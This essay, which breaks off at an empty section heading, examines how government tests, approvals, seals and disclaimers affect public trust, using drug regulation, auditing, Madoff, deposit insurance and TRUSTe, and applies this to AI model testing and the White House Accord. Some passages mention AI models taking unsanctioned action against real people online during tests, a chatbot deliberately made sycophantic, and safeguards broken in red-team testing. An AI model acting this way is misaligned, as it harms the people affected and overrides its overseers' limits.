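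Calling a drug "promising" had about the same effect as calling it a "breakthrough", even though "promising" isn't an official category. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from praise, although a reader could reasonably think that a drug the FDA itself calls a breakthrough has stronger support than one that merely meets the criteria. This is a reason to worry when officials praise AI companies' voluntary pledges, as the Biden White House did, because the adjectives may influence people more than the news that a company has signed a pledge.

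### The expectation gap in auditing

Accountants have long called this kind of misunderstanding the expectation gap, which the Journal of Accountancy defines as the difference between what the public thinks an independent accountant is responsible for and the accountant's actual responsibilities. An auditor checks whether financial statements are fairly stated in all material respects, but investors who lose money in a fraud often feel that the auditor should have guaranteed there wasn't one.

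People can misunderstand what was checked as well as how thoroughly it was checked. In the late 1990s the American and Canadian accounting institutes launched WebTrust, a seal for online shops. To award it, an accountant examined the shop's business and security practices but not its goods. Houston and Taylor (1999), in *Consumer Perceptions of CPA WebTrust SM Assurances*, asked 106 accounting students to judge a company that sold online. The seal raised their opinion of the products' quality but not their confidence in the company's business and security practices. Perceived quality mattered most to whether they would buy from a site with the seal.

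The seal thus reassured people about something nobody had checked, but not about what the accountant had checked. The participants were students considering one imaginary case when online shopping was new. They were also future accountants, who should be better than most shoppers at understanding what such a seal covers. Twenty-four years later, the Swiss label for digital services similarly raised trust in medical AI, although its auditors did not measure accuracy.

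A more recent experiment deals with how thorough the check was. Accountants who review a company's environmental report can provide either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to give an opinion that the information is fairly stated. For limited assurance, they do considerably less, and report only that they found nothing to suggest a serious misstatement. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) showed a company's disclosure about its water use to business students, who stood in for small investors, and to auditors with almost nine years' experience on average. They told some people in each group that the disclosure had received limited assurance, and told the rest that it had received reasonable assurance.

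The investors noticed the difference and were less confident in the disclosure with limited assurance. But they did not lower their confidence far enough, and trusted it significantly more than the auditors did. The two groups agreed about the disclosure with reasonable assurance. Auditors are an imperfect benchmark, since they have to consider their reputations and possible lawsuits. But if auditors were just more cautious than other people, they should also have been less confident than the investors about reasonable assurance.

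People therefore overrated the weaker check and judged the stronger one about right, which fits the evidence that people overreact most to weak signals. The weaker check is also much more common. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, fewer than 10% of large American companies that publish such reports pay for reasonable assurance, the stronger check.

Readers may understand levels of assurance better when a report explicitly compares them. *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* describes an experiment in which some assurance reports included statements contrasting how much evidence each kind of review collects and how much assurance it provides. Readers couldn't tell limited from reasonable assurance without these statements, which improved their understanding of the difference. Outside reviews of AI companies could benefit from similar statements,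 since METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports differed so much in depth.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Someone who knows exactly what an approval covers can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute made this argument about the European Union's AI Act in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2023), while the Act was still a draft. The EU promised its citizens trustworthy AI, but they argue that in practice the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

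Under the final Act, the developer of a high-risk system must reduce its risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable". For many systems, the developer makes that judgement itself. Calling a risk acceptable means deciding that society should tolerate it, given the benefits and the alternatives. A single decision at the point of sale can't settle whether a system is trustworthy, because that depends on who relies on it and for what. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in public institutions and found that trustworthiness also depends on the organisation that uses the system and on people's experience of it over time.

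A government might examine a new AI agent and decide that the country gains more from its release than it loses from occasional fraud. That decision may be sensible, but it gives very little guidance to a woman deciding whether to hand the agent her bank login, because she would bear the loss if she were defrauded. People can also accept a risk without trusting anyone, as commuters do when they take an unreliable bus because there is no other.

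Regulators have to draw a line somewhere and can't assess each customer's reasons for trust, and a system that has met a demanding standard of acceptable risk is probably safer than one that hasn't. But officials don't have to call that system "trustworthy". They could say that they found its remaining risks acceptable for a particular use, which would be accurate and would let readers decide whether their own use is similar.

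### A government test in a model card

A model card could include the sentence "The UK AI Security Institute tested this model before release", which would be true of Claude Fable 5.2. The sentence contains no claim of approval, and a lawyer would find nothing wrong with it.

A reader who made the same mistake as the 39% would assume that only very safe models pass, although UK AISI refuses to certify any system as safe. A reader who thought like the accounting students would take the sentence as evidence that the model gives good answers, but the institute looks mainly for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Nearly a third of Americans think the FDA approves drug advertisements, so some readers will probably assume that the institute checked the model card too.

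The closest evidence comes from medicine. For *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025), Yoo, Stroud and colleagues built labels for patients, based partly on the original model card template, and discussed them with 18 people who had heart problems. One label described a smartwatch app that the FDA had cleared, and the other described an uncleared tool that predicts low blood pressure during surgery. Half of the patients said the regulatory status had raised or lowered their trust.

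In the study by Yoo and colleagues, many of the 18 volunteers struggled with the term "510(k)", the FDA's name for the kind of clearance the app had received, but found it reassuring anyway. A 510(k) clearance generally means that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is a lower bar than full approval. The label was partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because it presented the clearance as a sign that the app was safe and effective. Some participants also seemed to stop thinking about the technology once they reached the regulatory status. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but if a line about a regulator can lead people to stop reading, its position in the document matters, and so does what follows it.

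People who work with AI may also look for a name they recognise. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners a simple label giving an AI model's accuracy and energy use, modelled on the energy labels on washing machines. The practitioners' trust depended mostly on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer seemed. They disagreed on whether an outside body should issue it or developers could certify themselves.

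### General disclaimers

The obvious remedy is to tell people that an official act is not an approval. American securities law has taken this approach since the 1930s. A company that sells shares to the public files documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff may review its disclosures but do not judge whether the shares are a good buy. The prospectus, the document that describes the offer, must state that the SEC has not "approved or disapproved" the shares and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence.

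The ban restrains the seller, so it does not depend on anyone reading the prospectus. The notice helps only investors who read it, understand it and connect it with their decision. A similar ban for AI would stop a developer from saying "CAISSI approved our model" when CAISSI had only tested it, but it would not help customers who take "CAISSI tested our model" to mean that CAISSI approved it.

Disclaimers on food supplements are a discouraging precedent. Under a 1994 law, a manufacturer may advertise that a pill supports, say, a healthy heart, but must print on the label that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. Twenty-five years later, a quarter of Americans surveyed still thought the FDA approves supplements. The figure might have been higher without the disclaimer, so the survey alone can't show that the disclaimer failed. But in a 2015 research review in *Health Affairs*, Aaron Kesselheim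 and colleagues concluded in their title that mandatory disclaimers on supplements "do not reliably communicate the intended issues".

The disclaimer may fall short partly because it doesn't address safety. *Dietary Supplement Intake, Adverse Effects, and Reasons for Use*, a review of research on American service members, cites a study in which 38% of supplement users believed that the law requires makers to prove their products safe. The disclaimer is about health claims, so a service member could believe all of it and still be wrong about safety. But this omission doesn't explain every misunderstanding. Some focus group participants trusted supplements because they thought the FDA approves all supplement labels, even though many of those labels carry a notice indicating otherwise.

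AI companies and legislators now use warnings of the same general kind. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict in their life with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters its users and takes their side. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable. A quarter of the participants saw no warning, and the rest saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first stated that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added a sentence to that warning about harm to relationships and well-being.

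The banner saying the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust) and made them less inclined to use it again. The warnings did not clearly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right, or make them more willing to apologise or make amends.

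Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. Their figures only partly support this. The stronger warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 0.11 drop in trust in the chatbot's competence. The effects on belief could be due to chance, but so could the difference between them and the effects on trust. The conclusion is better supported for people's willingness to make amends, where the estimated effects were close to zero. However, the researchers asked about intentions and did not check whether anyone apologised.

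In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) raises the possibility that a disclaimer could increase trust. Some of the study's 52 participants wrote that a notice about possible mistakes made an AI seem honest or aware of its limits. This evidence is weak because it comes from a few written comments. The study's measure of influence also looks unreliable, because participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer and 3.26 when there was a banner at the top. But one of the heart patients also said of the label's page on limitations, "I like the honesty of it."

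That reaction can be reasonable, because a developer who reports a particular failure has disclosed something that a less candid competitor might have hidden. A stock warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't deserve the same credit, since any company can easily print one.

### Statements about specific gaps

Short statements about what is missing from the evidence have a better record. In their 2011 trial, Schwartz and Woloshin also asked people to choose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to reduce heart attacks and the other shown only to lower cholesterol. People also chose between two equally effective heartburn drugs, one newly approved and the other on the market for eight years. Some participants first read a brief explanation of why the difference mattered. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013), a later article, is their own account of the results and of their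 other research on drug information.

The table shows these results alongside those of other experiments. The first number is the share without the statement, and the second is the share with it.

| What people read | Effect on belief | Effect on choice or intention |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cholesterol does not always mean fewer heart attacks (Schwartz and Woloshin) | – | Chose the drug that reduced heart attacks: 59%, 71% |
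| It takes time to establish that a new drug is safe (Schwartz and Woloshin) | – | Chose the older drug: 34%, 53% |
| The "breakthrough" drug's approval is contingent on further evidence (Medical Xpress) | Thought it had been proven to save lives: 31%, 10% | – |
| This chatbot is AI, not human (Ibrahim and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change |
| This chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Slightly less trust | No clear change in willingness to make amends |

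For both pairs of drugs, explaining what the evidence lacked changed the choice of about three in ten of the people who would otherwise have chosen the other drug. Some participants also got direct advice, such as to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks, but they chose no better than those who got only the explanation.

The wording of the "breakthrough" explanation also made some difference. When it used the FDA's standard phrase, that continued approval "may be contingent" on further evidence, 16% of readers still thought the drug had been proven to save lives. The share fell to 10% when Krishnamurti and colleagues changed "may be" to "is".

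Cherla, in *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, tested five statements about gaps in the evidence on 1,105 American adults in 2025. Participants imagined being a 38-year-old woman with lung cancer whose doctor suggests a newly approved drug. At first, 67.4% said they would probably take it. After they read one of the statements, 57.3% said so. The largest drop, almost 15 percentage points, followed the statement that researchers had shown only that the drug shrinks tumours, and that nobody knew whether it helps patients feel better or live longer. The statement that patients had been followed for only a short time had no significant effect.

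This study had no control group. Everyone answered the same question twice with bad news in between, and some may have changed their answer because they thought they were supposed to. The differences between the statements suggest that people also paid attention to the content. It is less clear than in the cholesterol trial whether they chose better. Only 10% of patients in the woman's position survive five years, and for some of them a drug that might only shrink the tumour could be worth trying.

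The participants changed their choices more than their beliefs. The share who felt certain that the drug would work fell only from 37.1% to 34.5%, which could be chance. In a German trial reported in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) wrote eight summaries of the evidence for an invented tinnitus drug. They similarly found that even a description of large uncertainty did little to change how effective people thought the drug was. Perhaps people sensibly treat a gap in the evidence as a reason to be careful rather than as a sign that the drug doesn't work.

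There is evidence that the specific statements about drugs change what people choose, while the evidence for the AI warnings is mainly that they change what people think of the chatbot. This contrast is suggestive, but the experiments are not directly comparable. Choosing between two drugs is easier than admitting that you were wrong in a quarrel, and none of the experiments tested a general disclaimer against a specific statement on the same product. The drug choices were also hypothetical, a limit that Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) notes for the cholesterol and heartburn trial.

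The largest effect came when people could see results for two products in the same format. Schwartz and Woloshin designed a one-page "drug facts box", with a table showing how often good and bad outcomes occur with and without the drug. In a trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with the box chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw the standard advertisements. The two researchers have a financial interest in the idea because they co-founded and hold shares in a company, Informulary. But the 37-point gap is large, and the task had a right answer.

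Their example of the antidepressant add-on Abilify shows what such a table adds to an official document. The FDA-approved label said Abilify was "superior to placebo" in reducing depression scores. A patient would learn from the table that the drug improved scores by an average of 3 points on a 60-point scale, and that an extra 21% of patients developed a severe inability to keep still. Both descriptions are true. The FDA had all the figures, but they were in its public review documents, which typically run to hundreds of pages.

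Drug companies write their own labels, much as AI developers write their own model cards, and the FDA reviews and approves the text. Many doctors and patients assume that the FDA writes the labels itself. Approved labels can still omit important facts. When the FDA approved a higher dose of the dementia drug Aricept, the label did not mention that the agency's own medical and statistical reviewers had recommended against approval. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* points out that omissions like this spread because reference works and advertisements draw on the label.

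A model card could carry a similar statement, as in this invented example: "UK AISI spent three weeks attacking the safeguards that stop this model from helping hackers. It got past them twice, and we fixed both faults. It did not test the model's medical advice." This covers what was tested, what failed and what was left out. The last sentence gives the firm with the tool for pharmacists a reason to run its own tests.

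The FDA has resisted adding such information to drug labels because it fears overwhelming people. One of the heart patients did complain that the AI label was "too much reading", but three sentences should not overwhelm anybody. It's harder to see why a developer would volunteer the last two. UK AISI can't refuse to approve a model card the way the FDA can refuse to approve a drug label, so the surest way to get all three sentences to readers would be for the institute to publish them itself.

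## Reassurance: less vigilance and less demand for safeguards

Reassurance is a fall in worry, vigilance or demand for safeguards that comes from signs that someone is in charge. Official involvement can reassure people without giving them any opinion about a product, whereas people who misread a drug approval or a line in a model card hold a mistaken belief about a particular product. A government endorsement may or may not reassure the people who hear about it.

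Suppose the woman who is considering letting an AI agent pay her bills hears on the radio that the White House now has a system for reviewing new AI models. She has no idea whether Claude Fable 5.2 is safe, but she stops reading articles about AI fraud. When a friend asks her to sign a petition for compulsory audits, she replies that the government seems to be dealing with it. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump's Safety Theater Makes No Sense* reports that developers of open models are exempt from the White House system. The woman worries less about those models too, because the news reassured her about AI in general.

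A survey that asks how far someone trusts one AI agent could entirely miss a general sense of reassurance. The experiments in which approval made people less vigilant, or less likely to want a second opinion, all concerned a named product. To detect reassurance in general, researchers have to look at what people stop checking and asking for.

### Edelman's theory

The political scientist Murray Edelman gave the best-known account of this effect in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He wanted to explain why Americans kept supporting regulators that, according to many studies, did little to protect them.

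Edelman's earlier article, *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), defines quiescence as the absence of protest. Edelman preferred the word to "apathy" because apathy is a state of mind, whereas protest can be observed. A group may be quiet because it doesn't care, thinks protest is futile or is satisfied. A satisfied group may have received a resource, such as lower prices, or only a symbol suggesting that somebody has dealt with a threat.

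Edelman contrasts organised interests, which are usually small, have precise information and know which resources they want, with the general public, which is large and unorganised and has only a rough idea of what a law does. Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010) quotes his claim, from the book's central chapter, that the parts of a regulatory law that matter least for who gets what tend to receive the most publicity. The public hears about those parts, feels protected and stops pressing for more, even if the promised benefits never arrive. Edelman concludes that such laws, by calming the public, let organised groups take more "than would be possible if the legal symbols were absent".

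Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, argues, for example, that if private power companies could raise electricity prices whenever they pleased, large rises every year or two would set off massive protests. When a public commission permits the same rises, few people complain. This can happen without anyone lying. Edelman thought the most powerful political symbols came from people who believed in them, since officials like to be reassured as much as anyone else.

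Edelman thought symbols had the most influence where people are anxious and can't easily tell whether a policy protects them. People who want a traffic light, by contrast, can see whether they have one. AI safety fits both conditions unusually well, since almost nobody outside a developer can tell whether its safety framework has made a biological attack less likely.

But people who feel reassured may be right. Residents who stop worrying about their water after the council builds a treatment plant have good reason to. Edelman relied on economists' studies to show that regulators offered consumers little protection, and applying the theory to a new case requires the same kind of evidence. The absence of protest isn't enough, because people may be quiet when they are well protected, when they wrongly think they are, or when they have given up.

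The Econlib post applied Edelman's theory to Elizabeth Warren's role in setting up an American agency to protect financial consumers, and treated Warren as a reassuring symbol. One reader asked why, if that was so, the banks were fighting Warren. The question can serve as a test, because opposition from an industry suggests that it has something to lose, although another reader wondered whether the banks were only pretending to object. The White House Accord does badly on this test because Meta's chief executive helped to devise it. That isn't conclusive, since a company may welcome a demanding rule if it expects its rivals to find compliance harder.

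### Madoff and the SEC's examinations

Bernard Madoff confessed in December 2008 to running a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with new investors' money. The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency had missed it, and his office reported the findings in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). Kotz told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) that the SEC had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, one of which listed about 30 warning signs, and had carried out two investigations and three examinations related to Madoff's investment business.

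The table shows what the staff focused on each time and how close they came to the check that would have exposed the fraud. Front-running is trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price change. The NASD was the securities industry's own regulator.

| Inquiry | What staff concentrated on | The check they did not complete |
|---|---|---|
| Examination and investigation, 1992 | An associate of Madoff's whom they suspected of a Ponzi scheme | They got trading records from Madoff instead of from the depository itself |
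| First of two overlapping examinations, 2004–05 | Front-running | They drafted a letter asking the NASD for trading data but never sent it |
| Second of those examinations | Front-running | A financial institution reported no activity in Madoff's account, and nobody followed this up |
| Investigation, 2006 | Whether Madoff should register as an adviser, and whether fund investors had been told enough | The NASD reported that Madoff held no options on a date they had asked about, and they took no further steps |

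The SEC never verified through an independent party that Madoff was trading at all. The two teams examining him in 2004 and 2005 did not know about each other until Madoff told one that the other already had the information it wanted. A Ponzi scheme could get through inquiries like these about as easily as an honest fund, so getting through them was very little evidence of honesty.

Kotz concludes that the SEC's examinations lent Madoff credibility and encouraged more people to invest. Madoff told potential investors about the examinations without being asked, and cited them again when somebody hesitated. This often reassured people who had developed doubts during due diligence, the checks that investors make before they hand over money.

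Those checks could have protected them. Many private firms with no power to demand documents looked at Madoff's operations and decided that investing would be unwise. Some noticed that he claimed to trade enormous volumes of options, although there was no sign of anyone on the other side of the trades. The SEC considered the same warning signs and dismissed them.

The inspector general's evidence is much better on what the SEC did than on what investors would otherwise have done. Kotz's team took testimony from or interviewed 122 people and searched about 3.7 million emails, but it did not compare investors who knew about the examinations with similar investors who didn't. Some people would surely have invested anyway, because Madoff was a respected figure who reported steady profits. The case shows that official scrutiny can reassure people while they are doing their own checks, but it doesn't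 show how often this happens.

Madoff used SEC examinations as an endorsement by talking about them, although the SEC never recommended him. Investors could not see how little the examiners had verified. Customers likewise cannot see how much a confidential government review verified when an AI developer mentions one, even if the developer is honest.

### Deposit insurance

Madoff's investors had no protection to replace the checks they skipped. Bank depositors who stop checking usually are protected, so deposit insurance is a good example for distinguishing sensible calm from misplaced calm. Under deposit insurance, a government or a common fund promises to repay customers if their bank fails. *Market Discipline*, a paper on the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's site, explains that fully protected depositors have no reason to monitor what their bank does.

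A hypothetical example shows how insurance can remove a depositor's reason to check her bank. A woman has $10,000 in a bank with a 5% chance of failing and losing everything, so her expected loss is $500. Studying the bank's accounts would tell her whether to move her money, but would take $300 worth of her time. Without insurance, the study is worthwhile. If insurance covers 60% of her deposit, her expected loss falls to $200 and the study is no longer worthwhile. A company with $1 million in the same bank, with the same share insured, would still expect to lose $20,000, so it should keep checking.

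The evidence fits this pattern fairly well. In *The Impact of Explicit Deposit Insurance on Market Discipline*, Ioannidou and de Dreu used a setting that resembled a natural experiment to study market discipline, the pressure depositors put on risky banks, for instance by moving their money or demanding higher interest. This discipline fell significantly once insurance covered more than 60% of a deposit and disappeared at 100%. Most of it had come from large depositors.

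*Market discipline and deposit insurance* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Huizinga, 2004) also found less discipline in countries with explicit insurance, where banks could pay depositors lower interest. But an earlier version of the research, *Market Discipline and Financial Safety Net Design*, reported that interest rates still reflected how risky each bank was, so some depositors were evidently still monitoring their banks' risk.

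Even when depositors have good reason to be less vigilant, this can harm others, because their vigilance restrains banks. *Deposit Insurance, Market Discipline, and Bank Risk*, by Karas, Pyle and Schoors, studies the introduction of deposit insurance in Russia, using the fact that it covered households but not firms. Banks that lost more market discipline when the scheme began were more likely to take greater risks afterwards, and they failed more often.

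Before federal deposit insurance, several American states set up their own schemes, which covered some banks but not others. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) shows that insurance removed the discipline that still constrained uninsured banks. When crop prices rose during the First World War, insured banks took on more risk and competed aggressively for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby. The insurance systems collapsed when prices fell after the war. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the research, depositors had seemingly believed that the schemes could protect them, and were left with losses.

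Depositors in those states had better reason to be calm than someone who hears about a government AI test, because the state schemes at least promised to pay. UK AISI and CAISI do not compensate anyone if a model they tested empties a customer's bank account. The test may make that less likely, but the customer would lose just as much if it happened, so she still has most of her reason to set a spending limit.

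Deposit insurance can prevent losses just by keeping people calm, because a rush of frightened depositors can bring down a sound bank. *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Depositor Behavior in a Banking Crisis?* cites evidence that countries with explicit deposit insurance before the 2007–08 financial crisis saw very few runs by depositors, although uninsured lenders did run. Worry about an AI model does not cause it to malfunction, so officials who reassure the public about AI can't claim, as bank regulators can, that reassurance is part of the protection.

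### Do safety measures make people careless?

Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether people respond to protection by taking more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* started the argument in 1975. It compared road deaths after American law began to require seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars with the number predicted from earlier trends. Total deaths were no lower than predicted. Some of the data suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars while more pedestrians were being killed, as if drivers had responded to the extra safety by driving less carefully.

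Later research mostly contradicted Peltzman. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American states' seat belt laws reduced deaths inside cars without significantly increasing deaths among people outside them. In 2019 Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of bicycle helmets. Eighteen found no sign that wearing a helmet was associated with riskier behaviour, and only two, both from the same laboratory, fully supported risk compensation.

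Child-resistant medicine caps are a closer comparison to reassurance than seat belts are, because parents rely on the cap when they decide where to leave the bottle. Kip Viscusi's *The Lulling Effect* (1984) found no clear benefit for aspirin after American regulators required the caps to prevent poisonings of small children, while poisonings from painkillers not covered by the rule increased. He suggested that the caps had lulled parents into taking less care with medicines in general. But Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency responsible for the caps, estimated in 1996 that child-resistant packaging had reduced young children's deaths from prescription medicines by about 45%. Both could be right, since the caps may make parents somewhat careless and still save lives.

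Risk compensation is therefore a weak argument against most safety equipment, which would still help if people became a little less careful. If a device cuts deaths per crash by 40% but leads to 20% more crashes, deaths still fall by 28% (0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72). If a government announces that it has tested an AI model but the test changed nothing about the model, users gain no protection to offset their carelessness, so a 5% rise in their mistakes means roughly 5% more harm. If the testers found a fault behind a tenth of the harm and the developer fixed it, total harm would still fall by 5.5% despite the extra mistakes (0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945).

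### Less demand for rules

If people think someone is already handling a danger, they may give up their own precautions and also stop asking for laws against it. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies can reduce demand for laws by regulating themselves. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. The conservation group Audubon helped with the study of activists.

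Relatively modest voluntary programmes, in which companies limited their own environmental harm, made all three groups of participants less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

Edelman expected symbols to work mainly on a large, poorly informed public, but in these results they also influenced activists and officials, who follow the subject closely. Reassurance may reach further than Edelman thought. Alternatively, these people may have been responding reasonably, because a programme that solves part of a problem also weakens the case for a strict and expensive law. To show that a programme had reassured people too much, researchers would have to compare the fall in support for the law with how much of the problem the programme solved.

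Voluntary action can also increase demand for regulation. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* discusses Malhotra and colleagues' experiments on six environmental issues and reports two further studies, in which news that companies had changed their practices could increase support for a law requiring the same practices. The effect depended on people's politics. A company's announcement may alert people to a problem they had not thought of as a matter for law.

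The two sets of results may be compatible, because the later studies asked about a different kind of law. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws stricter than what companies were already doing, whereas the later studies asked about laws that would make the companies' own practices compulsory. Voluntary action could plausibly raise support for a law that makes existing practices compulsory, by showing that companies can operate under it, and lower support for a stricter law, by making it seem unnecessary. If so, an AI company's pledge to undergo outside audits could build support for a law requiring audits while weakening support for a licensing system.

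Less demand for law can have benefits. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents an economic model of how regulators, companies and boycotts interact. When companies can regulate themselves, the government saves administrative costs, but action may come later. The savings are worthwhile if the companies do what they promise, but otherwise the public gains nothing from the wait.

### Could the White House Accord have this effect?

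The White House Accord resembles the programmes that reduced demand for strict rules. It is voluntary, it asks for fairly modest controls and audits, and most of the leading American developers signed it. Zuckerberg stressed that every major American lab had committed to it, and wide participation was the feature that made voluntary programmes most persuasive in the experiments.

The Accord's effect is hard to predict, partly because it carries a president's signature, whereas Malhotra and colleagues studied environmental programmes in which companies restrained themselves. Edelman would expect the signature to make the Accord more reassuring, but people who distrust Trump may find it less so. The text also leaves open the possibility that its steps might later become law, which some readers could take as a reason to press for such a law and others as a reason to wait for one.

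The public was already uneasy about AI at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) mentions a recent poll in which 79% of Americans called AI safety more important than having frontier models, and 73% said they would resist an AI data centre in their neighbourhood. These figures give a rough baseline, but a single poll cannot show whether the Accord changed public opinion. The 79% were also choosing between safety and having the most advanced AI, and someone could prefer safety while thinking that the companies' own audits were enough.

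If a later poll found less support for regulation, the Accord would not necessarily be the reason, because people were hearing other news about AI in 2026. Gizmodo reports that, in tests by UK AISI, new models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Members of both parties in Congress proposed a law requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Such news could raise support for regulation while the Accord lowered it, and a poll would then show no change. Support might also fall because people had given up on Congress, which Edelman would also have counted as quiescence but not as reassurance.

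An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing the Accord to a random group of people and not to others. It would need to ask about at least two laws, one that made the Accord's audits compulsory and one that let officials block a model's release, because the Accord might raise support for one and lower it for the other. A third group could read the same promises without the president's name, which would separate the effect of the government's involvement from that of the companies' promises.

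## What a developer's official ties reveal about its safety

An experiment could show whether the White House Accord reassures people, but not whether the companies that signed it are safer than those that didn't. If careful developers sign pledges and agree to government tests while careless ones stay away, a company's official ties are evidence of safety even when officials have examined very little. If careless developers join just as readily, the ties aren't evidence either way, and if they are more eager to join than careful ones, the ties are evidence that a company is less safe.

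### When joining a scheme is a signal

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when an act can reveal a quality that nobody can observe directly. Employers can't tell how productive applicants will be, but they can check who has a degree. Suppose studying takes more effort for less productive people, and graduates' higher wages are worth that effort only to the more productive. Then only the more productive people get degrees, so a degree is evidence of productivity even if the course taught nothing useful.

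Developers deciding whether to join an official safety scheme face a similar choice. In the invented figures below, the gain is the customers and goodwill that membership brings, and the burden is everything the developer has to do to join and stay in.

| Scheme | Safe developer | Unsafe developer | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | Gains $10m, pays $4m | Gains $10m, pays $15m | Only the safe one |
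| Easy | Gains $10m, pays $1m | Gains $10m, pays $2m | Both |
| Equally expensive for everyone | Gains $10m, pays $8m | Gains $10m, pays $8m | Both |
| Easy, and useful mainly as cover | Gains $0.5m, pays $1m | Gains $10m, pays $2m | Only the unsafe one |

Membership is a sign of safety only in the demanding scheme, where the safe developer already runs most of the required tests but the unsafe one would have to fix faults and delay a launch. A high price isn't enough by itself, because paying the same $8 million as everyone else shows only that a developer has the money. The last row is a case of what economists call adverse selection, in which the safe developer already has a good reputation and gains little from joining, while the unsafe one needs membership to look safe.

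The threat of expulsion can deter an unsafe developer from joining a scheme that is otherwise easy to join. Suppose public expulsion would cost the developer $40 million in lost business. If the organisers have a 25% chance of catching it, the expected cost of joining rises from $2 million to $12 million, and it stays out. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is only $6 million, and it joins. If the organisers never expel anyone, the cost falls back to $2 million, even if the rules allow expulsion.

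### Seals for websites

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a private certifier. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had endorsed such certification in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation and cited TRUSTe as an example.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman tested whether sites with the seal were better than others. (Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, is not Murray Edelman, the theorist of political symbols.) His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited websites, entered a new email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

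Of roughly half a million popular sites, 924 had TRUSTe's seal. By SiteAdvisor's measures, 50 of those (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. Untrustworthy sites were therefore about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal, and seeing it should have made a shopper slightly less confident in a site. The difference was still statistically significant among sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups, so it did not arise merely because TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites.

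A bad site could easily join TRUSTe, which relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. By its own account, TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the research, saying that about 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without the seal being informative, which depends on whether the bad sites were the ones that failed. TRUSTe could have argued more convincingly that its rules covered privacy and did not restrict the junk mail and spyware that SiteAdvisor measured. (Benjamin Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledges the mismatch.) But that defence would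 not have helped shoppers who took the seal as a sign of an honest business.

If a seal is worthless, people should eventually learn to ignore it, and companies should stop paying for it. Benjamin Edelman suggests that this can take years because some people learn slowly, and that in the meantime the good reputations of early members make the seal valuable to less trustworthy companies that join later. None of the 28 sites with a TRUSTe seal in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites with one in January 2006. These figures assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

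A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, seems to have done better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow about three dozen privacy rules. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy. The scheme seems to have separated good sites from bad, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the study's estimate suggests that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, though that result could also be due to chance. The vetting was also slow, and the bureau eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

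### Chemical plants with good reputations

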